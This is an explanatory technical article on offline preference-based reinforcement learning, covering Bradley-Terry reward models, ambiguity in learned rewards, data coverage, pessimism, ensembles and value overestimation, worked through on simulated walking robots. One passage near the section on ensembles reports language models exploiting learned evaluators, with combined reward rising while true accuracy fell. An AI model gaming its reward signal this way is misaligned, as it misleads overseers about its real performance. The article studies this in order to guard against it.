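# Reward errors and value overestimation in offline preference-based reinforcement learning

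## Learning a policy from recorded behaviour and recorded preferences

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions that maximise a numerical score, called the reward. Usually the program learns by acting, collecting rewards and adjusting its behaviour. In offline preference-based reinforcement learning, it learns instead from a fixed record of behaviour, produced earlier by other controllers or by people, and a small fixed set of human judgements about which of two recorded clips was better. It must use these to work out a way of acting that the judges would like, without trying actions or receiving rewards.

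Researchers work under such limits for practical reasons. Good walking involves speed, energy use and an upright torso, and Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preference Transformer* how much effort and expertise it takes to combine such aims into one number. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) observe in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* that learning by trial requires either physical runs, which can be unsafe, or a simulator faithful enough to replace them. Jiang and Xie (2025) remark in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that an accurate simulator can be hard to build at all when patients or students are part of the environment.

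The approach uses two estimates, and either can be too high. The first is a reward model, a function that assigns a number to each action in each situation and is trained to match the human judgements. The reward error is this number minus the true reward. The second is a value function, which adds up predicted future rewards. Value overestimation means that this sum exceeds the total reward the program would actually receive.

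### States, actions and value

The example throughout is Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot that researchers use as a standard test. At each time step the robot is in a state $s$ (for example, the positions and speeds of its joints) and takes an action $a$ (a motor command), which leads to the next state $s'$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions, and a hundred steps make about three seconds of video.

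The benchmark's reward for Walker2d is the forward speed of the torso, minus a penalty for effort, plus a bonus for not falling. Here it serves as the true reward $r(s,a)$. Researchers withhold it from the learning program and use it to score the finished policy.

The return of a trajectory is the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. If the robot is tipping forward on its left leg, $Q^\pi$ gives the expected return from pushing off hard now and then walking as $\pi$ prescribes.

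A Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation, which ties its value at one step to its value at the next:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big],$$

where the expectation runs over the next state $s'$ and the action $a'$ that $\pi$ takes there. The equation makes learning from records possible, because a single recorded transition $(s,a,s')$ with a reward attached is enough to compute a sample of the right-hand side. One basic algorithm, fitted Q-evaluation, starts from an arbitrary guess at $Q^\pi$, computes the right-hand side for every recorded transition, fits a new function to those numbers and repeats. Computing one estimate from another in this way is bootstrapping, and it can introduce errors even when the rewards are exact. To improve the policy, the program then shifts it towards actions with higher estimated Q-values.

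Since the equation works on single transitions, the learned policy can join parts of different trajectories into a path that was never recorded whole, which researchers call stitching. In an example from Shin and colleagues, the data held a simulated robot's journeys between random points of a maze, and the human judge favoured counter-clockwise motion. The learned policy circled the maze repeatedly, although no recorded trajectory contained a full circuit. Stitching is much of the appeal of offline reinforcement learning over plain imitation, but it relies on the program's own estimates of which pieces are worth joining.

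### From comparisons to rewards to a policy

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages that most methods follow. The first fits a reward model to the comparisons. The second uses that model to assign a reward to every recorded transition, then runs an ordinary offline algorithm on the labelled data.

For Walker2d, Kim and colleagues themselves judged pairs of three-second clips, or segments. They chose the segment in which the robot better met its objective of moving as far to the right as possible at low energy cost. They had instructions to mark down a robot that was about to fall, slipped or walked on one leg, even if it had travelled further. If the segments were nearly tied, they were to choose the one in which the robot travelled further. If they still could not choose, they could label the segments equal.

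To turn such choices into rewards, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that a judge is more likely to prefer the segment with the higher total reward. For segments $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$ and a reward model $\hat r$,

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\right)+\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t)\right)}.$$

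Let the label $y$ be 1 if the judge preferred $\sigma^1$, 0 if the judge preferred $\sigma^0$, and 0.5 for a tie. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the preference dataset,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) + (1-y)\log P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1)\,\big].$$

If the model's total for $\sigma^1$ is 2 higher than its total for $\sigma^0$, the formula gives $\sigma^1$ an 88% chance of winning. The pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the judge preferred $\sigma^1$ and 2.13 if the judge preferred $\sigma^0$. In the second case, training pushes the totals back towards each other. The loss is the same wherever in the segments the difference arose, so the comparisons leave much about the rewards of individual steps undetermined. Most methods use this simple sum, but Kim and colleagues built a reward model in which a reward can depend on what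 happened earlier and some steps weigh more than others.

Many experiments replace the human judge with a script that picks whichever segment has the higher true reward. This saves the expense of human labelling, but Kim and colleagues found that the script and human judges often disagreed. In one Walker2d pair, the script's label did not account for the robot falling over. Results with scripted labels are therefore weaker evidence about human judgement than about how well a method recovers a known reward.

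In the second stage, the fitted model supplies $\hat r(s,a)$ for each transition in the behaviour dataset, and $\hat r$ replaces $r$ in the Bellman equation. Kim and colleagues then trained a policy with Implicit Q-Learning, an offline algorithm. On one Walker2d dataset, a policy trained with a standard reward model fitted to 100 human comparisons scored 108.3, against 107.8 with the true reward, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. On a dataset for Hopper, a related simulated robot, the same method with 500 comparisons scored 11.6, against 83.1 with the true reward, though individual runs varied widely. Both Hopper scores came from the same behaviour data and offline algorithm, so the loss must have started with the reward labels, but how much the second stage added to it cannot be determined from the scores.

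Some methods skip the reward model. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) trains a policy directly on the comparisons. Yang and colleagues first learn a general representation of the environment, then use the comparisons to search within it. The two-stage procedure is still more common, and it is the one where reward error and value overestimation can occur together.

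### Two datasets, two kinds of coverage

The comparisons and the behaviour come in separate datasets. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the typical arrangement as one dataset with a few preference labels and another with none. The behaviour dataset is much larger, and researchers usually take the compared segments from it. Kim and colleagues used 100 or 500 comparisons for each locomotion dataset and up to 1,000 for a harder maze task. Using 2,000 comparisons is now common. Yang and colleagues treat that number as standard, and Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used 2,000 pairs labelled by crowdworkers.

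A preference dataset can cover fewer states than its number of comparisons suggests. A hundred pairs of hundred-step segments contain at most 20,000 steps. In one of their set-ups, Yang and colleagues drew 2,000 pairs from 400 segments, or 10,000 transitions, so each segment appeared about ten times. Adding comparisons of the same segments gives the reward model more information about how those segments rank, but none about states that don't appear in them.

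Coverage is the term for how well a dataset represents what a given policy would do. Jiang and Xie define it with a ratio. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its discounted time that policy $\pi$ would spend on a state and action, and $d^D(s,a)$ the share of the dataset that they make up. Then

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}.$$

If a policy spends a tenth of its time on a manoeuvre that makes up a thousandth of the records, the ratio for that manoeuvre is 100. Jiang and Xie derive a standard bound on the error of the policy's estimated value. The bound grows with the square root of $C_\pi$, so a ratio of 100 makes it ten times as large as a ratio of 1 does. If the policy does something that isn't in the dataset, the ratio is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing.

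The behaviour dataset may cover a policy well even when the preference dataset covers it poorly. Suppose one Walker2d segment in a thousand shows the robot recovering from a stumble. A behaviour dataset of 10,000 segments would hold about ten recoveries. A hundred comparisons use 200 segments, and if these are chosen at random, there is an 82% chance that none shows a recovery. In that case, the second stage would have real data on how to recover, but its rewards for doing so would be extrapolated from other movements.

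### Pessimism, and why no trial can settle the matter

Thin coverage does the most harm when a program picks whichever option looks best. Jiang and Xie explain this with a choice among a few options with random payoffs. For example, suppose the robot must commit to one of three gaits, each of which carries it between 0 and 10 metres, and the recorded trials are those below. The low estimate is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval.

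| Gait | Trials on record | Average in record (m) | Low estimate (m) | True average (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stride | 400 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Long stride | 100 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Hop | 1 | 8.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The hop has the highest average because its single trial was lucky. A program that maximises the average picks the hop and gets 2 metres. Adding more options with one trial each would make the problem worse, because one lucky trial among them is enough to give an option the highest average.

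Pessimism scores each option by a low but plausible estimate. Here it selects the short stride, which falls short of the best gait by half a metre instead of three and a half. In general, if the intervals are valid, the option with the highest low estimate, $\hat a$, is worth at least that estimate, which is at least as high as the low estimate of the truly best option, $a^*$. The loss therefore cannot exceed the gap between the true worth of $a^*$ and its low estimate, in this case 1.4 metres. This bound does not depend on how badly the record misjudges the hop.

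The same reasoning applies to whole policies as well as single options. A program that maximises plain estimates needs data that cover every policy it might choose. Jiang and Xie show that a pessimistic program can do nearly as well as a good policy even if the data cover only that policy. However, it may pass over a better policy that the data barely cover.

With live trials, the robot could hop again. After twenty more hops at an average of 2 metres, the recorded average would fall to 2.3 and the mistake would be gone. Many online algorithms deliberately favour uncertain options for this reason. Offline, the estimate stays at 8 metres until someone deploys the policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes coverage as inherited, and the learner can only guard against its limits.

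In the same way, offline training removes a means of correcting mistakes in the reward model. Kim and colleagues worked online when they taught the Hopper robot to do double backflips. Every 10,000 steps, they gave 100 new judgements on behaviour the robot had collected, refitted the reward model and relabelled the earlier data. Three rounds were enough. If a reward model trained this way overrates an odd movement, the robot soon starts to perform it, and a judge can object. A fixed preference dataset doesn't allow this correction. Shin and colleagues' method lets the learner choose which recorded segments to show a judge, but the learner still cannot show a movement that nobody recorded.

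Pessimism in the second stage may not make up for this. Suppose the behaviour dataset contains 5,000 hops, no comparison includes one, and the reward model happens to assign hopping a high reward. The hop is among the best-covered gaits by number of transitions, so a pessimistic estimate computed from the behaviour dataset alone will barely lower its value. Tu and colleagues make the related claim that overestimated rewards make some stitched paths look better than they are, which undermines the pessimism on which the offline stage depends. If they are right, a pessimistic offline algorithm could still fail because of the labels it receives. This leaves open whether the errors of the two stages make each other worse. If they do, the restraint on the policy may need to depend on how uncertain the reward is, or it may be enough to restrain each stage separately.

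## What preferences leave uncertain about the reward, and how a maximiser exploits it

Reward error is easiest to study in a contextual bandit, a problem that lasts one step. The program observes a state, picks an action, receives its reward and stops. There are no future rewards to predict and so no value function to introduce errors, which means a bad choice must come from the reward model. A few of the examples below add up rewards over several steps, but those sums are exact.

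### A constant that comparisons cannot reveal

Adding 0.1 to the output of a Walker2d reward model at every step raises the total for each hundred-step segment by 10. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two totals, so its predictions and the loss stay the same. However many equal-length segments a judge compares, the labels fit the original and shifted models equally well.

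The constant does no harm in a one-step problem, where it raises the reward of every action equally. But a Walker2d episode ends when the robot falls. If one policy keeps the robot upright for 200 steps longer than another, a constant of 0.1 adds 20 to the gap between their total rewards. A constant of −0.1 subtracts 20, which can make falling early the higher-scoring choice. Discounting reduces the effect. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a constant of 0.1 adds 8.7 over the 200 steps, discounted to the first of them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that, when episodes vary in length, two rewards that differ by a constant can have different best policies and still produce identical preferences, so even unlimited data would not distinguish them.

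*Parenting* (2019) considers a reward model that gives 1 for reaching a goal, −1 for an irreversible side effect and 0 otherwise. Suppose a short cut causes the side effect but saves four steps. Under this model, the short cut scores 1 less than the longer, safe route. If we subtract 0.3 from the reward at every step, the four saved steps are worth 1.2, so the short cut scores 0.2 more. Researchers can remove the ambiguity about this constant by fixing the average reward, but *Parenting* warns that the chosen value can substantially change the learned behaviour.

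Another option is to change the task. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) removed variable-length episodes and replaced early endings with a penalty that the program had to learn, so that the rule for ending an episode would not give away information about the task. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests adding endless zero-reward steps after each ending. The constant then applies only to the steps before the ending, so a comparison that includes some of the added steps gives information about the constant.

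### Credit, scale and extrapolation

A judge labels whole segments, so it is unclear which step earned the label. Suppose a judge prefers a hop followed by a stride to another segment, which three reward models all score at 0. The first model gives the hop 2 and the stride 0, the second gives the hop 0 and the stride 2, and the third gives the hop 5 and the stride −3. All three give the preferred segment a total of 2, so they predict the judge's choice equally well. But a policy that picks the single step with the highest reward would hop under the first and third models and stride under the second. Further comparisons can separate the rewards of the two movements if the movements appear in different combinations.

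*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) compares learning from one label per trajectory with learning from a reward at every step. For trajectories of $H$ steps, the single label raises the paper's bound on the policy's loss by a factor of $H$, so keeping the same bound takes $H^2$ times as many trajectories, or 10,000 times as many when $H = 100$. Ren and Xie prove that when the label is a noisy total of the rewards, no algorithm can avoid this increase in the worst case, even with two actions and predictable transitions. Their bound for preference labels grows with $H$ at the same rate. Practical problems can be much easier than the worst case. Kim and colleagues, for example, used only 100 comparisons on one Walker2d dataset and matched the score obtained with the true reward.

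The size of a reward gap is also hard to learn from few labels. If a judge compares two segments once, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the model's total reward for the winner minus its total for the loser. The loss falls from 0.13 at a gap of 2 to 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10, so training pushes the gap towards infinity unless something stops it. This happens even if the judge had only a 60% chance of making that choice, which corresponds to a true gap of 0.4. If the judge compared the same pair a hundred times and split 60 to 40, the fitted gap would settle near 0.4.

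*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) attributes much of the trouble with learned rewards to this effect. In its example, the judge rarely compares some of the three actions. The fitted preferences are far from the true ones, and the policy converges to an action whose true reward is zero. The paper proposes learning from pairs with enough comparisons and largely ignoring the others. Other methods limit the gap itself.

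The last source of error is extrapolation. Suppose the judge has compared only two walking speeds, 1 and 2 metres per second, and the true reward gap between them is 1. At speed $v$, rewards of $v$ and $v-(v-1)(v-2)$ both fit this perfectly, because they have the same values at those two speeds. But at 5 metres per second, the first is 5 and the second is −7. Which value the model learns there depends on its form and how it was trained, not on the labels.

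More labels of the right kind reduce all of these uncertainties. Comparing new combinations of steps helps separate the steps' rewards, repeating a comparison gives a more precise estimate of the gap, and comparing high-speed segments tests the extrapolation. Comparing segments of different lengths can even identify the constant. All of this assumes that the judge chooses as the Bradley-Terry formula describes.

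### When the model of the judge is wrong

*Models of human preference* questions whether people add up the rewards within a clip. In its example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, a car on the verge of crashing escapes with a scrape. If the penalty is 1 for a scrape and 100 for a crash, the first clip contains no penalty and the second contains a penalty of 1, so the standard formula gives the first clip a 73% chance of being preferred. The paper suggests that most readers would probably choose the second.

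Its alternative is that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the expected return lost by taking worse actions than the best available. The first driver lost 100 in this way. The second did as well as anyone could from that position and lost nothing. For a single step, regret is the negative of the optimal advantage,

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ and then acting as well as possible, and $V^*(s)$ is the expected return from acting as well as possible throughout.

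If judges choose by regret, their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with $A^*$ in place of $r$. A standard reward model then learns $A^*$, up to a constant, however many labels it receives. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* notes that a program can still use the fitted numbers directly by picking the action with the highest one in each state, because the constant doesn't affect that choice. The constant does matter if the program treats the numbers as rewards and adds them up.

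The formula also rules out cyclic preferences. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, point to evidence of such cycles in human choices, especially when the labels come from many people. Suppose 60% of judges prefer gait A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three gaits the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair, however many labels are collected.

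It is harder to say how often this matters. Ye and colleagues observe that reward models for language models are about 70% accurate, and take this as a sign that the formula may be too simple. But noise in the judgements could explain the same figure, since a judge who follows the formula exactly picks the better option only 70% of the time when the two options' rewards differ by 0.85.

Scripted judges also violate the formula because they always pick the higher total, so a gap of 0.01 gets the same label as a gap of 50. *Models of human preference* proves that, in some environments, no number of such labels is enough to find the best policy. For example, suppose a safe action earns 1, while a risky action earns either 0 or $R$ with equal chance. The script's labels show only that $R$ is more than 1 and that 1 is more than 0. If $R$ is 1.5, the risky action earns 0.75 on average, so the safe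 action is better. If $R$ is 3, the risky action averages 1.5 and is better. A noisy judge would prefer $R$ to the safe reward 62% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so many comparisons would reveal the difference.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

If a program picks the action with the highest estimated reward, that estimate will be too high on average, even if the reward model's errors average zero for each action. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the model's error on each is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. The higher estimate is +1 three times in four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5, although the chosen action is still worth 0.

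The same thing happens with any number of actions. If $\mathbb{E}[\hat r(a)] = r(a)$ for every action, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat r(a)\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(a)\big] = \max_a r(a).$$

The left side is the average estimate for the chosen action. The right side is the true reward of the best action, which is at least as high as the true reward of the chosen action. The average reward error of the chosen action is therefore never negative, and it is positive whenever errors can change which action has the highest estimate.

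More options make the effect stronger, but slowly. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the largest error averages about 1.5 among 10 actions, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive a general bound for a program that draws $K$ candidate answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest average score from several learned judges. If that average has no offset common to all the candidates, and its errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$, then

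$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement}] \le \sqrt{2v\log K}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] \le 2\sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

The loss here is the true quality of the best candidate minus that of the chosen one. Adding the same offset to every candidate's score raises the winning score but doesn't change the loss, as with the constant in a one-step problem. For a robot with continuous motor commands, $K$ is not a simple count, because similar commands tend to have similar errors.

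Overestimation doesn't hurt the program's performance if the actions are equally good. It does when the program must choose between a good action whose value is estimated accurately and many bad ones whose values are estimated poorly. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the model's estimate of it is exact, while twenty others are worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. There is a 97% chance that at least one of the twenty looks better than the good action.

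### One misleading label in a thousand

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example in which one label makes the best-fitting reward model fail, no matter how many other labels there are. The judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(a)=\theta^{*\top}\phi(a)$, with weights $\theta^*=(-1,\ 0.1,\ 0.9)$. There are four actions, and the dataset contains $n-1$ comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ and one comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$.

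The table shows the example worked out for $n = 1{,}000$, assuming that the single comparison goes the wrong way and the other 999 split as expected.

| Action | Features | True reward | Best-fit reward | Penalty multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 31.6 |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 31.6 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

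Actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ differ only in the second feature, so the 999 comparisons provide good evidence about that feature's weight. The only evidence about the first weight comes from the single comparison between $a_2$ and $a_3$. The judge should prefer $a_3$, which is better by 1, but under the formula $a_2$ has a 27% chance of winning. If $a_2$ wins, minimising the loss raises the first weight to the limit that Zhu and colleagues place on the size of the weights. Then $a_1$ looks better than $a_4$, and $a_2$ looks better than $a_3$. The program picks $a_1$ or $a_2$, whose true reward is at least 1 lower than that of $a_4$, the best action.

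Zhu and colleagues multiply a 0.26 chance of the misleading label by a 0.5 chance that the other labels are unexceptional and by a loss of 1, which gives 0.13. Their theorem states that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. One step of the printed proof requires $n$ to exceed 500, but the result also holds for smaller datasets. The fit can resist the misleading label only if there are at least six other comparisons and more than 80% of them favour $a_1$, and the chance of that is at most about 2%.

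The failure depends on the judge comparing $a_2$ and $a_3$ only once, even as the dataset grows. Enough comparisons between them would correct the best fit. The example therefore shows that a large total number of comparisons doesn't prevent this failure when the program can choose actions that appear in few of them.

Zhu and colleagues also analyse a pessimistic version of the method:

1. Fit the weights to the comparisons as before.
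2. Form a confidence set of all weights close to the fitted ones. The set is narrow for features on which the compared actions often differed and wide for the rest.
3. Score each policy by its lowest expected reward under any weights in the set.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

With linear rewards, the lowest score equals the fitted reward minus a penalty, which is the radius of the confidence set times the multiplier in the table. The radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, but the multiplier for $a_1$ and $a_2$ grows as $\sqrt n$, so their penalty does not shrink as $n$ grows, while the penalty for $a_4$ does. The score of $a_3$ is always 0. If the set contains the true weights, $a_1$ and $a_2$ cannot score above their true rewards of −0.9 and −1, so the pessimistic program picks $a_3$ or $a_4$ and loses at most 0.1.

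For the general case, let $d$ be the number of features and $x_i$ the difference between the features of the two actions in comparison $i$, and let $\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ and a suitable small $\lambda$, the loss of the pessimistic policy is at most

$$C\,\Lambda\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \Lambda = \left\lVert(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}_s[\phi(s,\pi^*(s))]-v\big)\right\rVert_2 .$$

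The coverage assumption is that $\Lambda$ stays bounded, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $v$ is a reference vector that the user may choose. This requires the compared actions to differ often on the features that distinguish the best policy from the reference. As in Jiang and Xie's analysis, covering one good policy is enough, because the same kind of bound holds against any policy that the comparisons cover well. Under this assumption, four times as many comparisons halve the bound, and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

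The reference vector is needed because comparisons reveal only differences. Suppose two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). They never differ in the first feature, so its weight adds the same unknown constant to both rewards. With $v=0$, this constant can make $\Lambda$ arbitrarily large, even though it has no effect on the choice. If $v$ equals the features of the second action, the constant cancels and $\Lambda$ is at most 1.

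The guarantee has two practical weaknesses. The number $C$ includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, because a judge who almost always picks the same winner gives little information about the size of the gap in reward. The guarantee also assumes that rewards are linear. For nonlinear reward functions, Zhu and colleagues' bound on the estimation error has a term that does not vanish with more data. They also note that the algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network.

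### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

With neural networks, a common substitute for the confidence set is an ensemble of reward models fitted to the same comparisons from different random starting points. The models should agree where the data tightly constrain their predictions, but may disagree where they extrapolate.

Shin and colleagues chose which pairs of segments to ask about by how much an ensemble of reward models disagreed on them. If a fraction $p$ of the models predict that one segment will win, the disagreement is $p(1-p)$, which is 0 when they all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. This measure depends only on the predicted winners, so the unknown constant in each model cannot affect it. On a scale where 100 is the policy's score with the true reward, asking about the pairs with the most disagreement gave 93.5 on a small maze, against 78.2 for random pairs. It did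 better than random on four of the five tasks, which were selected because uninformative rewards did badly on them. On the fifth, a traffic simulation, the policy scored 89.0 with disagreement and 110.1 with random pairs. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

The same idea can make a reward estimate pessimistic, by subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's spread from its average. Suppose three members give a hop rewards of 8, 1 and −3, and a stride rewards of 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9. Under the first member alone, the hop has the higher reward. The hop's average is 2 and its standard deviation is 4.5, so subtracting one standard deviation leaves −2.5. The same calculation gives the stride 2.9, so the stride scores higher. If all three members had given the hop about 8, the penalty would have been close to zero, whether or not the hop was good.

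Afrin and Shihab make this limit precise. Suppose member $j$ of an ensemble of $J$ has error $e_j=c+u_j$, where $c$ is an error that all members share and $u_j$ is its own independent error. If $D$ is the variance of the members' scores around their average, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

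Suppose two ensembles each contain five models, and each model has an error variance of 1.1. In the first ensemble, the models share 1.0 of this variance, so their average has an error variance of 1.02 and their expected disagreement is 0.08. In the second, they share none of it, so their average has an error variance of 0.22 and their expected disagreement is 0.88. The second ensemble's models disagree eleven times as much, but their average has about a fifth of the error variance.

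It is impossible to tell from the members' scores alone which situation applies. If the true quality of each answer changed by some amount and every member's error on it changed by the opposite amount, all the scores would stay the same. Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting a shared error requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

In Zhu and colleagues' example, the loss has a single best solution, so every ensemble member trained to that solution on the full dataset would reach the same wrong weights, whatever its starting point. The members would not disagree at all, even though the confidence set is wide enough to include the true weights. Training each member on a random resample of the comparisons would help somewhat, because about 37% of resamples would leave out the misleading label.

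Experiments with language models have found that multiple reward models or evaluators can share mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles resisted exploitation better than single reward models, particularly when their members were pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. Even then, some errors survived because all the members made similar ones. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained against several evaluators at first improved at school mathematics problems. With longer training, the evaluators' combined reward kept rising while true accuracy fell, as it had with a single evaluator.

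Disagreement may also be a weak guide to individual errors. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Gleave and Irving (2022) in which using an ensemble of language reward models to choose questions worked no better than choosing them at random, and the ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. Shin and colleagues' better results came from simulated control tasks with few labels, where new comparisons could still resolve much of the uncertainty. Their ensemble members differed only in their random initialisation and learned from the same labels, so the ensemble gives little protection against a misleading label or a gap in the data that affects every member.

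## Why value estimates come out too high on fixed data

A program can overestimate values even if every reward in its data is right, because a value estimate also includes predictions about later steps, and the program uses those same predictions to choose its actions. To isolate this source of error, we assume for now that every recorded transition has its true reward.

### One update, and its effect on earlier states

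Suppose Walker2d earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, and in state $s'$ any of four motor commands would keep it upright forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each command is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The program's estimates are 100.6, 99.1, 101.4 and 98.9, so their errors average zero.

The program now updates its estimate for the action that led to $s'$. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm for finding the best policy, the number it fits, called the target, is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

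$$y = r + \gamma\max_{a'} Q(s',a') = 1 + 0.99\times 101.4 = 101.39.$$

The correct value is 100. An average over the four estimates would have given exactly that, but the maximum picked the most overrated command.

The state before this one then bootstraps from 101.39. Without further errors, discounting slowly shrinks the excess, from 1.39 to 0.51 a hundred steps earlier. Usually, though, the estimates contain new errors at every state, and the maximum selects among them again. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer*, give a formula for the size of the effect. If there are $m$ actions with independent errors spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, one update overstates the target by an average of between 0 and

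$$\gamma\,\epsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}.$$

The average excess is largest when all the actions are equally good. With four actions and $\epsilon = 2$, it is then 1.19. If every state along the path has four equally good actions and new errors of this size, the average excess reaches 11.4 after ten steps back and 75 after a hundred, and it approaches 119 on top of a true value of 100. If one action in each state were better than the rest by more than 4, the errors could not change which action had the highest estimate, and the average excess would be zero.

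A robot has too many possible commands to compare one by one, so many programs use an actor-critic method. One network, the critic, estimates $Q$. Another, the actor, is the policy, and training shifts it towards commands that the critic scores more highly. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger proved that these gradual shifts also cause overestimation in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018). Their proof assumes that the policy updates are small and that the critic does not, on average, underestimate the value of the policy that would result from updates based on the true values. They also compared a critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the returns from 1,000 episodes on Hopper and Walker2d, and found that the estimates were clearly too high.

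Their analysis also shows how small errors accumulate. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which an estimate falls short of its target after fitting. Substituting each step's estimate into the one before gives

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,(r_i-\delta_i)\Big].$$

A fitting error therefore has the same effect on the estimate as an extra reward. If every estimate is 0.1 above its target, $\delta$ is −0.1 at each step and the value is 10 too high.

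The interaction between actor and critic can make overestimation much worse. On Hopper, Fujimoto and colleagues compared critics that bootstrapped from their own latest estimates with critics that used a slowly updated copy. With a fixed policy, both kinds settled to similar values. When the policy was also learning from the critic, bootstrapping from the latest estimates made the values diverge wildly. The policy shifts toward actions the critic overrates, and the overrated values of those actions then enter the critic's next targets.

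### Actions that nobody recorded

All of those experiments were online, where new trials can correct an overrated action, as with the hop earlier. Suppose instead that the data are fixed and the critic gives a high value to a hard kick whose true value is only about 20, because it would topple the robot after about 22 steps. The state before the kick may appear in the dataset many times, but always with some other command. The policy chooses the next action used in the target, so the target can still include the critic's estimate for the kick. But no recorded transition starts with the kick, so the critic never fits a target for it. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the term extrapolation error for poor value estimates of state-action pairs missing from the data.

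A small error of this kind can be enough to ruin the estimates. Suppose the recorded command earns 1 and returns the robot to nearly the same state, so its true value is 100. The critic's estimate for the kick is always 0.5% above its estimate for the recorded command, and the policy picks the kick. The recorded command's value then has to satisfy

$$Q = 1 + 0.99\times 1.005\,Q,$$

which gives 198. If the kick's estimate is 2% higher instead, the multiplier on the right exceeds 1 and the value grows without limit. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) describes the same pattern in practice, with overestimates for missing actions compounding until the policy is very poor or learning collapses altogether.

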